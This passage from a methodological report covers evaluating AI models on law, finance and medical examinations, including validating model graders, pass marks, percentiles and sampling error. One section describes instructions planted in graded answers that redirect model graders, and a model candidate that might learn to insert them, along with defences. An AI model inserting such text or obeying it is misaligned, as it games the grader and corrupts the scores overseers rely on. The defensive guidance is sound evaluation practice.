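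OpRaise found that all three models pulled marks towards the middle, a fault that a different standard of comparison would not remove. On average, they marked an essay with an official 75 several points too low and one with an official 50 several points too high. The team tried 27 combinations of instructions for each model, some of which explicitly warned against this, but even the best combinations did not eliminate it. The models were therefore least accurate for the strongest and weakest students, including those near the pass-fail boundary.

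No study has run the same grader on both kinds of work with the same number of examiners, so the exact contribution of each factor to the gap is unknown. The standard of comparison probably explains more of it than the choice of model. OpRaise's results varied so much within a single subject that an evaluator should not expect a good result on one examination to carry over to another.

### How a high correlation hides generous marks

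As with human examiners, a constant difference in severity does not lower the correlation between two sets of marks. But if a grader gives every script three marks too many on a paper with a pass mark of 12, scripts that deserve 9, 10 or 11 will pass.

| Script | Examiners | Model grader |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6, fail | 9, fail |
| B | 9, fail | 12, pass |
| C | 10, fail | 13, pass |
| D | 12, pass | 15, pass |
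| E | 15, pass | 18, pass |

The correlation is 1, even though the grader has doubled the number of passes. The correlation is also 1 for any other grader whose mark equals a + b × the examiners' mark, as long as b is positive. A grader that moves every mark towards the middle can therefore have a correlation of 1 too.

The Polish marks show this with real scripts. The committee gave three scripts totals of 37, 30 and 8, while GPT-4o gave them 88, 90 and 85. The correlation between the two sets of totals is 0.80. Three scripts are far too few for a reliable correlation, but a reader who saw only that figure would not know that GPT-4o had passed three scripts the committee failed.

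Quadratic weighted kappa does penalise a constant shift, and is 0.67 in the example above. But it combines severity, spread and random error in one number, so the evaluator should also report the average difference in marks separately for weak, middling and strong scripts.

### Validating a grader

The quickest tests of the grader should come first. Nagl recommends giving it scripts whose correct treatment is already known, and several of these take only minutes to prepare.

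| Test script | What should happen |
|---|---|
| A blank answer, or a copy of the facts in the question | A mark near zero |
| The reference answer | A mark near the maximum |
| A sound answer with one required point removed | The loss of the marks for that point |
| A sound answer that reaches a defensible different conclusion | No loss for the conclusion |
| A sound answer with an invented authority added | No gain |
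| A sound answer with a sentence addressed to the grader | No change |

Lin's graders gave blank answers zero in all 432 gradings and gave official answers an average of 99% of full marks. Any grader should pass these two tests, but passing them does not show that it can tell an answer worth 55 from one worth 65.

The main test needs a held-out set of scripts that the evaluator has not used to choose the model, the prompt or the rubric. OpRaise chose its prompts using 153 of the essays and then included those essays in its final results, which may make the graders look slightly better than they are. If the grader will later mark new questions, the evaluator should hold out whole questions, because a prompt can suit the quirks of one question.

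Three examiners should each mark every held-out script without seeing the model grader's marks. The set should include scripts written by humans and by AI models, with many near the pass mark. If the differences between the grader's marks and the examiners' have a standard deviation of 3 marks, 100 scripts are enough to estimate the average difference to within about 0.6 marks.

Studies often compare a model with the average of several examiners and then compare the examiners with one another. This unequal comparison favours the model because an average contains less random error than a single examiner's marks. In BenGER, Nagl's benchmark of German legal case solutions, the model grader correlated at 0.76 with the mean of three examiners, while the reliability of a single examiner was 0.63.

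The model appears to be well ahead. But if one examiner has reliability r, that examiner's expected correlation with the mean of k others is:

r / √(r + (1 − r)/k)

With r = 0.63 and k = 3, this is 0.63 / √0.753, or 0.73. A fourth examiner would therefore have done almost as well as the model. This is only an estimate, partly because the two BenGER figures come from different sets of answers.

With three examiners, A, B and C, the evaluator can compare the model grader's marks with the average of B's and C's, then compare A's marks with that same average. Repeating this with B and then C left out gives three fair comparisons between the grader and a human examiner. If the examiners barely agree with each other, even a poor grader could match them, so the evaluator should fix the marking scheme first.

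The evaluator should count wrong passes and wrong fails separately, since a grader with equal numbers of each can get the overall pass rate right while misjudging many candidates. Suppose a grader's random errors have a standard deviation of 2 marks. If the grader has no bias, a script that deserves one mark less than a pass will still pass 31% of the time. That rises to 50% if the grader is one mark too generous, and 84% if it is three marks too generous.

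Examiners should therefore mark every script that the grader scores close to the pass mark. The grader's errors on the held-out scripts should determine how close. The range may be wide. Nagl cites a calculus exam in which people had to mark about 70% of the items to reach human accuracy.

It helps to use a second grader from another developer, because two models from the same developer may make the same grading mistakes. In Lin's study, graders from the same family differed by an average of 2.1% of full marks and graders from different families by 3.9%, so comparing graders from different families reveals more disagreements to investigate. A second grader also guards against a model favouring its own family's answers, although neither of the relevant studies here found that. Lin saw no meaningful preference, and GPT-4.1 in the CFA study was harsher on its own answers than on any other model's,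 relative to the human grader.

Two graders can agree and both be wrong. The three models in OpRaise came from different developers, yet all tended to pull marks towards the middle of the scale. In the Thai bar study, none of the 26 model graders reproduced one examiner's defensible reading of the rules. Disagreement is more useful because it shows an examiner which marks to check.

A model grader can check a statement more easily than it can notice that one is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured this with AI-written notes of medical consultations. Each pair of notes was identical except for one error, and the graders were given the transcript of the consultation. Eight grader designs gave the faulty note the lower score in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50–63% when it was a missing fact.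 Guessing would give 50%.

Rewording the prompt and taking votes helped little. Listing the facts that the note should contain and checking for each one helped more, but the better of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

These were notes rather than exam scripts, and a task-specific rubric already lists the expected points. The risk is greatest with broad criteria such as "analyses the facts fully", because the grader must work out what is missing. Evaluators can measure the problem by deleting one required point from each of about 30 good scripts. An examiner has to confirm that the point is gone, because good answers repeat points. When the medical team tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, 44% of attempts failed a check, mostly because the fact remained elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

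A model grader may follow instructions written in the answer it is grading. Nagl cites tests in which such instructions succeeded in an average of 56.9% of attempts across rubric-based graders. A human candidate could include them deliberately, and a model candidate might include them if its training had rewarded high marks from a similar grader.

The prompt should clearly separate the script from the grader's instructions and say that nothing in the script is an instruction. This reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. The evaluator should also search the scripts for text that addresses a marker or discusses the score, and pass any matches to an examiner. Deleting the text automatically is unwise because a law answer may legitimately quote an instruction. The final test in the table above shows whether the defences work.

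### Correcting a biased grader

A grader's harshness or generosity can vary with the model it is grading, so adding or subtracting the average difference found in validation may not correct its marks. On the CFA answers, GPT-4.1 was 5.6 points harsher than the human grader on average, but it was 14.1 points harsher on its own answers and 3.3 points more generous to those of o4-mini. Adding 5.6 points to every model's score would leave GPT-4.1's score 8.5 points below the human's mark and put o4-mini's 8.9 points above it.

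It is better to find the cause, such as a strict instruction or a missing rule on partial credit, correct it, and validate the grader again on new scripts. The examiners should approve any remaining adjustment, because it changes the standard candidates have to meet.

The evaluator also has to repeat the validation whenever the grader's model changes. Nagl cites updates that shifted a grader's severity by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale, enough to turn a fail into a pass. Using one fixed model version for the whole evaluation avoids this, and re-marking the same few scripts at intervals will show whether a provider has changed the model without notice.

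## Reporting the result: pass marks, percentiles, uncertainty and disclosure

Most readers want to know whether the model passed and how it compares with people. The evaluator can't determine either from the final marks alone. Deciding whether the model passed also requires the pass mark, which may be secret, and the model's percentile depends on which people the evaluator chooses for the comparison.

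### From marks to a pass

Examining bodies usually scale raw marks to allow for a paper's difficulty before they apply the pass mark. An evaluator can do the same only where the body publishes its rules. The public pass marks for the older Uniform Bar Examination run from 260 points out of 400 in Alabama and Minnesota to 273 in Arizona. But its essay marks are hard to convert, because the official method rescales them against other candidates' marks.

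Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, had to work around this. They gave GPT-4 an average of 4.2 out of 6, or 70%, on both the essays and the performance tests. They then credited it with the same proportion of the available points, which was 84 of 120 for the essays and 56 of 80 for the performance tests. Adding 157 points for multiple choice brought the total to 297.

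Under the official method, an average of 4.2 could be worth more or fewer than those 140 points. Suppose the multiple-choice scores have a mean of 144 and a standard deviation of 18, roughly what Martínez estimated for first-time candidates. If the human candidates' essays averaged 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.7, GPT-4's essays would be worth about 162 points. If they averaged 4.5 with the same standard deviation, GPT-4's would be worth about 136.

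The pass itself was fairly safe. Even in Arizona, GPT-4 needed only 116 points from its written work, an average of about 3.5 out of 6 by Katz and colleagues' conversion.

The CFA examination is harder to handle because its raw pass mark is secret. Patel and colleagues borrowed a 63% threshold for Level III, and another study used 65%. The table applies both thresholds to three results from Patel and colleagues' mock papers, where each result is the average of the two halves of the examination.

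| Model and prompt | Multiple choice | Constructed response | Average | At 63% | At 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, step by step | 65.9% | 58.1% | 62.0% | Fail | Fail |
| GPT-4o, direct | 63.6% | 62.8% | 63.2% | Pass | Fail |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 68.9% | 66.7% | 67.8% | Pass | Pass |

With the direct prompt, whether GPT-4o passes depends on which researchers' guess at the pass mark is used. If the pass mark is 63%, it passes narrowly. A score of 63.6% is 84 of the 132 multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o would have failed with one fewer correct answer, or with two fewer of the 396 marks for constructed responses.

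The result could also change if the model took the papers again. Patel and colleagues report standard deviations of 1.7 points for GPT-4o's multiple-choice score and 5.6 for its constructed-response score. If these are standard deviations across independent runs and the two scores vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. GPT-4o would then pass about 53% of the time with a 63% threshold and about 27% of the time with a 65% threshold.

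Setting a minimum score for each topic also makes the result depend more on luck. Patel and colleagues' Level II rule, for example, required at least 50% on each topic, but five of the ten topics have only about six questions each in an 88-question paper. A model with a 70% chance of getting each question right has about a 7% chance of scoring below 50% on six questions. If the questions are independent, it has about a 31% chance of missing the minimum on at least one of those five topics. An evaluator should use topic minimums only if the examining body does.

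When the official rule is secret, the evaluator should choose a threshold before seeing the marks, explain where it came from and show how the result changes at other plausible thresholds. "GPT-4o passes at any threshold up to 63.2%" is more useful than "GPT-4o passed". Leaving the score as a percentage is also better than converting it to the official scale, because a figure such as 3610 would look as if CFA Institute had calculated it.

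### Percentiles and tied scores

A percentile also depends on a guess about the reference population, the people the evaluator ranks the model against. Examinations with few possible scores produce many ties. GPT-4 got the top mark of 5 in Advanced Placement (AP) Biology, an examination for US school students. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), 15% of candidates get a 5, so the report lists the result as the 85th to 100th percentile. The range is sensible because the score doesn't show where GPT-4 would rank among the candidates who got a 5.

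Ideally, an examination's organisers publish a table for converting scores into percentiles, as they do for the US in-service examination for plastic surgeons in training. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) used that table to compare two models with 1,255 trainees who sat the 2021 paper. GPT-3.5 got 51% of the questions right, which put it at the 3rd percentile, and GPT-4 got 78%, which put it at the 97th. The study also gives percentiles for each year of training, so a reader can compare the models with beginners or with surgeons about to qualify.

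Those figures also show how percentiles can magnify a difference. A gain of 27 percentage points moved the model up 94 percentile points, because most of the trainees scored in between. A few questions can change a percentile considerably in the crowded middle of such a distribution.

### GPT-4 and the bar examination

The best-known dispute over a percentile began in March 2023, when OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Examination, around the 90th percentile. GPT-3.5 had scored 213, around the 10th. Katz and three colleagues had run the examination, and two of the four worked for Casetext, a legal AI company.

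The 90th percentile figure had little support. OpenAI's report cites official score distributions for several other examinations, but Martínez checked its references and found nothing about the bar. Katz and colleagues' draft mentioned the percentile only in a footnote, which referred to a chart from "a recent exam administration". The figure spread without that detail, and ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*, for example, compared GPT-4 with "test-takers" in general.

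The chart came from Illinois, which published percentiles for its own, similar examination until 2019. A score of 300 is at the 90th percentile in the February 2019 chart but at the 70th in the chart for a July sitting. The median score is about 264 in the February chart and about 282 in the July one. The February candidates were weaker because most people who sit in February have already failed in July. In Illinois's February 2021 examination, 426 candidates were repeating it and 284 were first-time candidates.

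Against the July candidates, Martínez put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile. But about 23% of July candidates nationally are also repeating the examination, so he made a further estimate for first-time candidates. No official distribution exists for them, and he had to build one:

1. First-time candidates average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. Because the official method scales the essays to match, he assumed the same average for the essays, which gives 287.6 overall.
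2. He assumed that total scores follow a normal distribution, and worked out its standard deviation from New York's pass mark and the share of first-time candidates who reach it. His results imply a standard deviation of about 35 points.
3. GPT-4's 298 is then (298 − 287.6) / 35, or 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, which is the 62nd percentile.

Martínez also compared GPT-4 with people who had passed, since headlines had often compared it with lawyers. He excluded everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark.

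| Reference population | Whole examination | Multiple choice | Essays and performance tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | About 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez's abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile among people who passed, while his results table puts it at the 45th. The 45th fits his other figures. He estimates that 31% of first-time candidates score below the pass mark of 270 and 62% score below GPT-4. So 31% of candidates pass but score below GPT-4, which is 45% of the 69% who pass. His conversion table gives the 48th percentile for a score of 300.

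His estimate that GPT-4's essays rank at the 15th percentile of people who passed is probably too low. He calculated it by removing everyone with an essay score below 135, as if they had all failed. But a strong multiple-choice score can make up for weak essays, so he left out some people who passed with worse essays than GPT-4's.

All of these estimates assume the score of 298 is correct, but Martínez also doubted the essay half of it. Katz and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" published by Maryland instead of using the official marking guidelines. Maryland's examiners do not say what marks those answers received. Official graders receive training and calibrate on a shared set of 30 essays. In this study, two of the researchers, a law professor and a practising attorney, discussed the answers and agreed on a mark for each, knowing which model had written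 them. They also showed samples to other lawyers, who gave the same or higher marks. Because the two main graders did not mark independently, nobody can calculate how closely they agreed.

GPT-4 also had an easier task in one respect than human candidates, who get the whole essay question at once. Katz and colleagues found that it wrote more detailed answers when it received one part of a question at a time, so they split up the questions and lightly reworded the parts.

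A modest change in GPT-4's essay score would greatly change its percentile. According to Martínez, taking nine points off the essays would lower GPT-4 on the essay half of the exam from the 48th percentile to the 31st among July candidates, and from the 42nd to the 24th among first-time candidates.

Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result, with 75.6% of answers correct against 75.7% in the original study, but found that it depended on the prompt. Accuracy was 70.9% with a bare request to answer the question and 79.5% with the best prompt he tried, which included worked examples. Among candidates who passed, this difference moved GPT-4 from the 48th percentile to the 82nd on the multiple-choice half. The prompt therefore mattered about as much as the choice between the February and July charts.

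Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) reports that the original authors, Katz and Bommarito, rejected his conclusion and stood by the 90th percentile. They considered it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, when law students may have been better prepared. They promised to correct misunderstandings in the final version of their paper, which appeared in April 2024 and based its main argument on the 297 points and the published pass marks.

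That reply does not answer the main objection. Stronger pre-pandemic candidates would make the estimate somewhat conservative, but using a February sitting raised it by about 20 percentile points. Both sides agreed that the lack of official distributions makes any conversion uncertain. Martínez's own estimates depend on an Illinois examination that was not quite the same as the Uniform Bar Examination, and on a normal curve that nobody could check. GPT-4 seems to have passed comfortably and scored somewhat above the middle of the July candidates, mainly because of its multiple-choice answers.

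GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the dispute has no bearing on what current models can do. But the same mistake is still easy to make, because any evaluator who wants a high percentile can compare the model with a weak group of candidates.

### Sampling error, runs and graders

An examination is a sample of the questions that the examiners could have asked. If a model answers a proportion p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is:

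standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model gets 74 of 100 questions right, the standard error of its score is √(0.74 × 0.26 / 100), or 4.4 percentage points. The 95% interval is 74 ± 1.96 × 4.4, or about 65% to 83%. A pass mark of 70% lies well inside that interval.

The model passed this paper, whatever the sampling error. The interval matters for judging whether the model is good enough to pass in general. A rough calculation that allows for sampling error in both scores suggests that it would pass another paper of the same kind about three times out of four. The evaluator would need about 460 questions, with the same share of correct answers, to put the lower end of the interval at 70%.

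Questions are often not independent. CFA item sets ask four questions about one case, and a model that misreads the case may get several of them wrong. The usual correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of questions per case and r is the correlation between answers on the same case. With m = 4 and r = 0.2, 100 questions count as about 63 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 4.4 points to 5.5.

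Running the model again on the same paper measures how much its score varies between runs. Suppose a model always gets 64 of the 100 questions right, always gets 16 wrong and has an even chance on each of the remaining 20. Its expected score is again 74, and the standard deviation between runs is about 2.2 points because only those 20 answers change. The 4.4-point standard error for a single run already includes this variation, so the evaluator should not add it again. Averaging a very large number of runs would remove this variation but leave a standard error of 3.8 points from the choice of questions.

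A confidence interval for a model's average on a fixed set of questions can be much narrower than one for its score on new questions. Martínez ran GPT-4 50 times on 200 multiple-choice questions and gives a 95% interval of 74.7% to 76.4%, which is the width one would get by treating all 10,000 answers as independent. This is a good estimate of GPT-4's average on those 200 questions. For a different set of 200 questions, the margin could be as wide as 6 points either way, about seven times as wide.

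For written answers, differences between graders add further error. The 5.6-point gap between the human grader and GPT-4.1 on the mock CFA answers is larger than the standard error in the example above, and adding questions would not remove it. The evaluator should report the total score from each grader and say whether the model would pass under all of them.

| To find out whether the score depends on | Keep fixed | Change |
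|---|---|---|
| The choice of questions | Model, settings and graders | The paper, or estimate the error from the number of questions |
| Chance variation in the model's answers | Paper, settings and graders | Nothing, but run the model again |
| The graders | The scripts | The examiner or model grader |
| The prompt or other settings | Paper and graders | One setting at a time |

When two models answer the same questions, the evaluator should compare them question by question. Suppose one gets 74 of 100 right and the other gets 70. If the first is right on ten questions the second misses, and the second is right on six the first misses, the standard error of the four-point difference is about 4.0 points. Treating the scores as if they came from different sets of questions would give 6.3 points. Either way, 100 questions are too few to say which of these models is better.

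Uncertainty in the score carries over to the percentile, where it is often larger. In the Illinois July chart, a score of 290 is at the 59th percentile and 310 is at the 82nd. For a score of 300, an error of ten points in either direction would therefore cover almost a quarter of the candidates. A percentile reported without an interval looks much more precise than the score it is based on.

### A fair comparison with people

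The surest way to avoid a dispute like the one over GPT-4 is to have people sit the same paper as the AI system, under the same conditions, and have the same examiners mark everyone. The Thai bar study came close to this with its 42 human candidates. Many evaluators instead use whatever human figures are available. Katz and colleagues compared GPT-4's 75.7% on multiple choice with an average of 68% for human candidates, and took the human averages for each subject from NCBE's online practice platform. People using a practice platform may not have finished revising, and may not try as hard as in the examination. GPT-4 probably still did better than the average candidate on multiple choice, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

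The human comparison group should also match the claim. To claim that a model performs like a newly qualified lawyer, an evaluator should compare it with people who have recently passed the examination, while a claim about students requires students at a stated stage of their course. Volunteers may be keener or more able than the usual candidates, or may make little effort because nothing depends on the result. Paying them partly by score encourages effort but does not make them typical, so the evaluator should report how they were recruited and how they did on any earlier examination.

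The evaluator should give the people and the model the same documents, aids and instructions, and report any condition that had to differ, such as the people's time limit and the model's token budget.

Percentiles from small groups are imprecise. If 21 of 42 people score below a model, the 95% interval for its percentile runs from about the 35th to the 65th, even if nobody disputes the marks. With so few people, it is clearer to report the count than the percentile.

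### What published studies leave out

Most evaluators do not publish these details, so readers can check few of them. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched a large catalogue of academic papers for work published between January 2022 and April 2026. From 112,303 records, they used a language model to select 18,574 papers that tested named language models on tasks in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. Most of these papers did not involve professional examinations, but the reporting problems are the same.

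The audit could read the full text of only about a quarter of the papers, and its figures on settings come from those.

| Detail | Share of full texts that gave it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% | 877 of 4,757 |
| Whether reasoning was on, for models with that option | 21.2% | 111 of 524 |
| Every setting that applied to the model | 1.2% | 36 of 3,052 |

Even among papers that used models with a reasoning option, only 2.2% mentioned it in the abstract. None of the 84 law papers gave every applicable setting. Medical papers gave dates more often than most, at 28%, compared with 5% of coding papers. An earlier audit that Gringras and Salahshoor cite found dates in 50.9% of 159 papers from leading medical journals, so higher standards are possible.

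These omissions matter more because the models are often out of date. Gringras and Salahshoor scored each paper's best model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and compared it with the strongest model available at the time of the test. The typical paper's best model was 10.45 points behind. For scale, Claude Opus 4.5 is about 8 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on that index. They also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. A doctor who reads in an abstract that AI fails at diagnosis may not realise that the researchers tested a small, old model with its reasoning switched off.

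The typical gap of 10.45 points is uncertain, largely because so many papers omit the test date. Where the date was missing, the audit assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the typical gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the gap was 3.52 points, but that figure may not apply to the other papers because researchers who report dates may also choose newer models.

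The audit has other weaknesses. Its search found only about 60% of the relevant papers in two subject areas that the researchers checked. Medical and educational studies made up a larger share of the papers with full texts than of the whole collection. A language model extracted nearly all the information, although two people checked a sample. Most importantly, a study's finding can still be correct if the model it tested was old. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, and they found no sign that papers with negative conclusions had tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones.

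To improve reporting, they propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. In plain words, it asks for the following.

| Part | Items |
|---|---|
| The model | 1. Exact version<br>2. Provider and how the researchers reached it<br>3. Dates of the evaluation |
| The claim | 4. Where the model stands in its company's range, and why the researchers chose it<br>5. Whether the claim concerns the best available models, models in ordinary use or one class of model<br>6. Any person or system used for comparison |
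| The settings | 7. Reasoning on or off<br>8. Reasoning effort or budget<br>9. Tools and search<br>10. Any surrounding software or multi-step procedure<br>11. Prompting method |
| The conclusions | 12. Randomness settings and number of runs<br>13. Whether the conclusions match the evidence |

Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that journals reject a paper without review if it omits item 1, item 5 or, where relevant, item 7. They estimate that these items take about two sentences to report. A separate specification of the same checklist instead makes items 1 and 3 the grounds for rejection, and the two versions have not been reconciled. For examinations, omitting the date should be grounds for rejection, because readers need it to judge whether the exam paper could have been in the training data.

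The checklist is a reasonable start, but it is still a proposal, and nobody has shown that it improves research. It also checks only whether researchers report something. An evaluator could describe a terrible prompt in full and satisfy item 11. And it was designed for evaluations in general, so it leaves out much of what determines an examination result. An examination report also needs:

- the source of the paper and any questions left out
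- the rubric, who marked the scripts and how closely they agreed
- the rule for choosing among several attempts, and any adjustment for length
- the source of the pass mark
- the marks themselves, with their uncertainty

### A newspaper test and a specimen report

Newspapers often test chatbots the day after a famous examination. *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026) describes a test of three AI services on 28 English reading questions and 46 mathematics questions from South Korea's November 2026 university entrance examination.

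| Service | English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, paid | 28 of 28 | 46 of 46 |
| Perplexity, free | 27 of 28 | 44 of 46 |
| ChatGPT, free | 28 of 28 | 32 of 46 |

Jung reports more than many academic papers do. He names the Claude model, gives its reasoning effort ("High"), quotes the prompt and says that the answer key came from the official examining institute. The exam was new, so it is unlikely to have been in the models' training data. But he does not name the models behind the two free services or say whether any of the three could search the web. Claude wrote code to check two of its mathematics answers. The times he reports are estimates.

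The scores don't reliably show which company has the better model. ChatGPT got only two mathematics answers wrong and marked another 12 as unconfirmed, so a different prompt or a paid account might have changed its score a lot. Perplexity left two questions blank because it could not read a chart and a graph in the uploaded files. Jung himself says the exercise was not a controlled ranking.

The standard error formula gives zero for Claude's perfect score, which would suggest that the model never makes mistakes. A better rule for a perfect score is that the true error rate could be as high as about 3/n, where n is the number of questions. With 74 questions, that is about 4%. The score also has no exact human equivalent, since the test left out the English listening questions and included all three mathematics electives, while students sit only one.

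A proper report does not have to be long. This one describes an invented model and an invented law examination:

> From 2 to 4 November 2026, evaluators tested Model X (version 2026-10-01) through its developer's API, with reasoning effort set to high, no tools or web search and a limit of 32,000 tokens per question. Two law lecturers wrote the paper for this test. It had 100 multiple-choice questions and 10 written questions, with the two parts weighted equally, and the evaluators excluded nothing. They settled on the prompt beforehand, using a different paper, and ran the model five times. It averaged 74% on multiple choice. Three qualified examiners, who did not know which scripts came from a model, marked all the written answers against a published rubric and gave them an average of 68%, with an intraclass correlation of 0.82. The overall score was 71%, or between 70% and 72% depending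 on the examiner, and the 95% interval for papers of this kind was 65% to 77%. The official pass mark is secret. The model passes at the 70% threshold that the evaluators chose beforehand and would fail at 72%. Sixty recent law graduates sat the same paper in a supervised three-hour session, and the same examiners marked their scripts. The model scored higher than 36 of them, placing it at their 60th percentile, with a 95% interval from the 48th to the 72nd. The evaluators have published the prompt, the rubric, the answers and every mark. These results apply to this version of Model X under these settings.

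## What an examination score shows about professional competence

Even if nobody disputes that a model passed a law examination, a law firm will want to know whether the model can do a new lawyer's work, and the examination is only a substitute for that work. According to Nagl, the facts in a law exam stand in for the file that a lawyer or a court receives, and writing the answer is practice for the analysis that comes before advice or a decision.

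Getting from "passed the examination" to "can do the work" takes four steps, and each needs its own evidence.

| Step | What could go wrong | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The marks are right | A faulty answer key or a lenient grader | A checked key, blind marking by several examiners, a validated model grader |
| The questions sample the field | Missing topics, or luck with one paper | Topic weights taken from a practice analysis, other papers, repeated runs |
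| The score reflects the same ability in a model as in a person | Memorised answers, or knowledge without the skills that usually come with it | Unseen and reworded questions, and a comparison of which questions people and models find hard |
| The ability carries over to practice | Work that needs skills the paper does not test | Results from real work, for several models with known examination scores |

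This kind of argument comes from Kane, a specialist in educational testing, whose steps are scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. The third row is an addition to Kane's steps that examining bodies rarely need, because all their candidates are people.

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) divides it into parts that roughly match the table. Content validity concerns whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability, ecological validity concerns real settings, and predictive validity concerns future performance. A review of 445 language model benchmarks, cited in the Spanish study discussed below, found that only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity.

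### Why a pass can mean less for a model

An examination can be a good test for people even though it leaves out much of the job, because people who know the tested material have usually learned other parts of the job too. Suppose that 95% of those who pass a law exam know the law it covers, and that 90% of those who know it can also interview a client, because their courses made them practise. Then about 86% of those who pass can do both (0.95 × 0.90), although the exam tested only their knowledge of the law.

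The 90% comes from long experience with law graduates. Nobody has that figure for a new model. Even if there is a 95% chance that the model knows the law, the chance that it both knows the law and can interview a client could be anywhere from 0 to 95%. Examiners don't test whether law graduates can save a document in the right format, because nearly all graduates can. AI systems sometimes fail to do this, as the freelance projects below show.

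People often train for years after an examination. *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance* (Benito, Isla-Jover and colleagues, 2026) describes how Spanish doctors compete for residency places through the MIR, which counts for 90% of their ranking, with their academic record counting for the other 10%. In January 2025, 13,711 people competed for 9,007 places, and those who got one began four or five years of training as resident physicians. A model with a higher score than any of them has completed neither the degree nor the residency.

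### The Spanish specialty examinations

*Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models question by question on Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. Of the 889 questions, 839 had a valid official answer. The models were GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5. Each of these six set-ups answered the questions once with a neutral prompt and once with an expert prompt, giving 12 configurations.

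The best configuration, GPT-5.2 at high effort with the neutral prompt, answered 795 questions correctly, or 94.8%. For 828 questions, the team had answers from all 12 configurations and figures for how many candidates answered correctly. The human percentages below exclude candidates who skipped the question.

| Examination | Questions | Candidates, average | Models, average | Correlation of difficulty |
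|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 203 | 67.7% | 95.9% | 0.30 |
| Nursing | 210 | 61.7% | 92.9% | 0.38 |
| Psychology | 209 | 55.2% | 89.8% | 0.49 |
| Pharmacy | 206 | 65.6% | 94.6% | 0.38 |
| All four | 828 | 62.5% | 93.2% | 0.40 |

The last column compares two rankings of the questions, one by how many candidates answered each correctly and the other by how many model configurations did. Identical rankings would give 1 and unrelated ones 0. The overall figure was 0.40 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.45), so questions that were hard for people were only moderately likely to be hard for the models.

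Some of that mismatch was inevitable, because the models got nearly everything right and most questions therefore tied for easiest. To allow for this, García-Hidalgo and colleagues simulated models that share one scale of difficulty with people and are simply better by the same amount on every question. In its simplest form, the assumption is:

odds that a model is right = K × odds that a candidate is right

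If K were 12, a question that 60% of candidates get right would have odds of 1.5 for a candidate and 18 for a model, so the model would get it right 95% of the time. On a question that only 20% of candidates get right, the model would succeed 75% of the time. The team set the advantage to match the models' real average score. The average correlation across the 2,000 simulations was 0.63, and none had a correlation as low as 0.40. The simulations also predicted about 51 questions that most candidates would miss and every configuration would get right, but the actual number was 147.

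This is decent evidence that the models were not just better versions of the human candidates, but the gap may be smaller than it looks. The 12 configurations came from only four models, so they tended to succeed or fail together. If each candidate has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, 12 independent candidates would all get it right 7% of the time, while 12 whose results always match would do so 80% of the time. A simulation that treats the configurations as independent will therefore predict too few questions that all of them get right, and too high a correlation.

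The study also has no second group of people for comparison. Experienced specialists might struggle with different questions than recent graduates do, but that would not mean the specialists lack medical competence. Measuring the correlation between specialists and graduates would show how unusual a correlation of 0.40 is.

The models' mistakes looked fairly similar to those of human candidates. When a configuration chose a wrong option, it chose the candidates' most popular wrong option 63.7% of the time. Choosing among the wrong options in the same proportions as the candidates would have given 64.9%. For every question that at least 80% of candidates got right, at most half of the configurations got it wrong, but the simulation also predicted this simply because the models scored so highly.

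All 12 configurations answered 668 of the 828 questions correctly and all 12 missed another 10, so only the other 150 questions distinguished between them. The six GPT-5.2 configurations scored between 787 and 795 out of 839, and with one run each, differences that small don't show which is better. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in the study, scored lower, at about 85%. The exam papers are therefore still useful for testing weaker models but not for ranking the strongest ones. The leading models at the end of 2026 are newer than any in the study.

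In the medical paper, the models received the images and got 89.9% of the image questions right, compared with 96.6% of the others. In the nursing and pharmacy papers, they answered without the images and got 71.2% of the image questions right, compared with 95.1% of the others. Comparing the two settings doesn't show how much the images helped, because the questions came from different professions. But 71.2% is a high score without the images, so many of those questions do not test whether a candidate can interpret an image.

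That 71.2% also leaves out ten nursing image questions for which the team had no candidate data. The study's totals imply that the models got none of them right. One configuration produced no readable answer to any of the ten, and the other 11 got all ten wrong. Guessing among four options would have produced about 27 correct answers out of those 110. The most likely explanation is a fault in how the questions reached the models, such as answer options that were themselves pictures. Leaving out these ten questions and one incomplete psychology question raises the best configuration's score from 94.8% to 95.9%. Even with an official answer key, an evaluator has to check whether the marks reflect the models' ability or a fault in the test.

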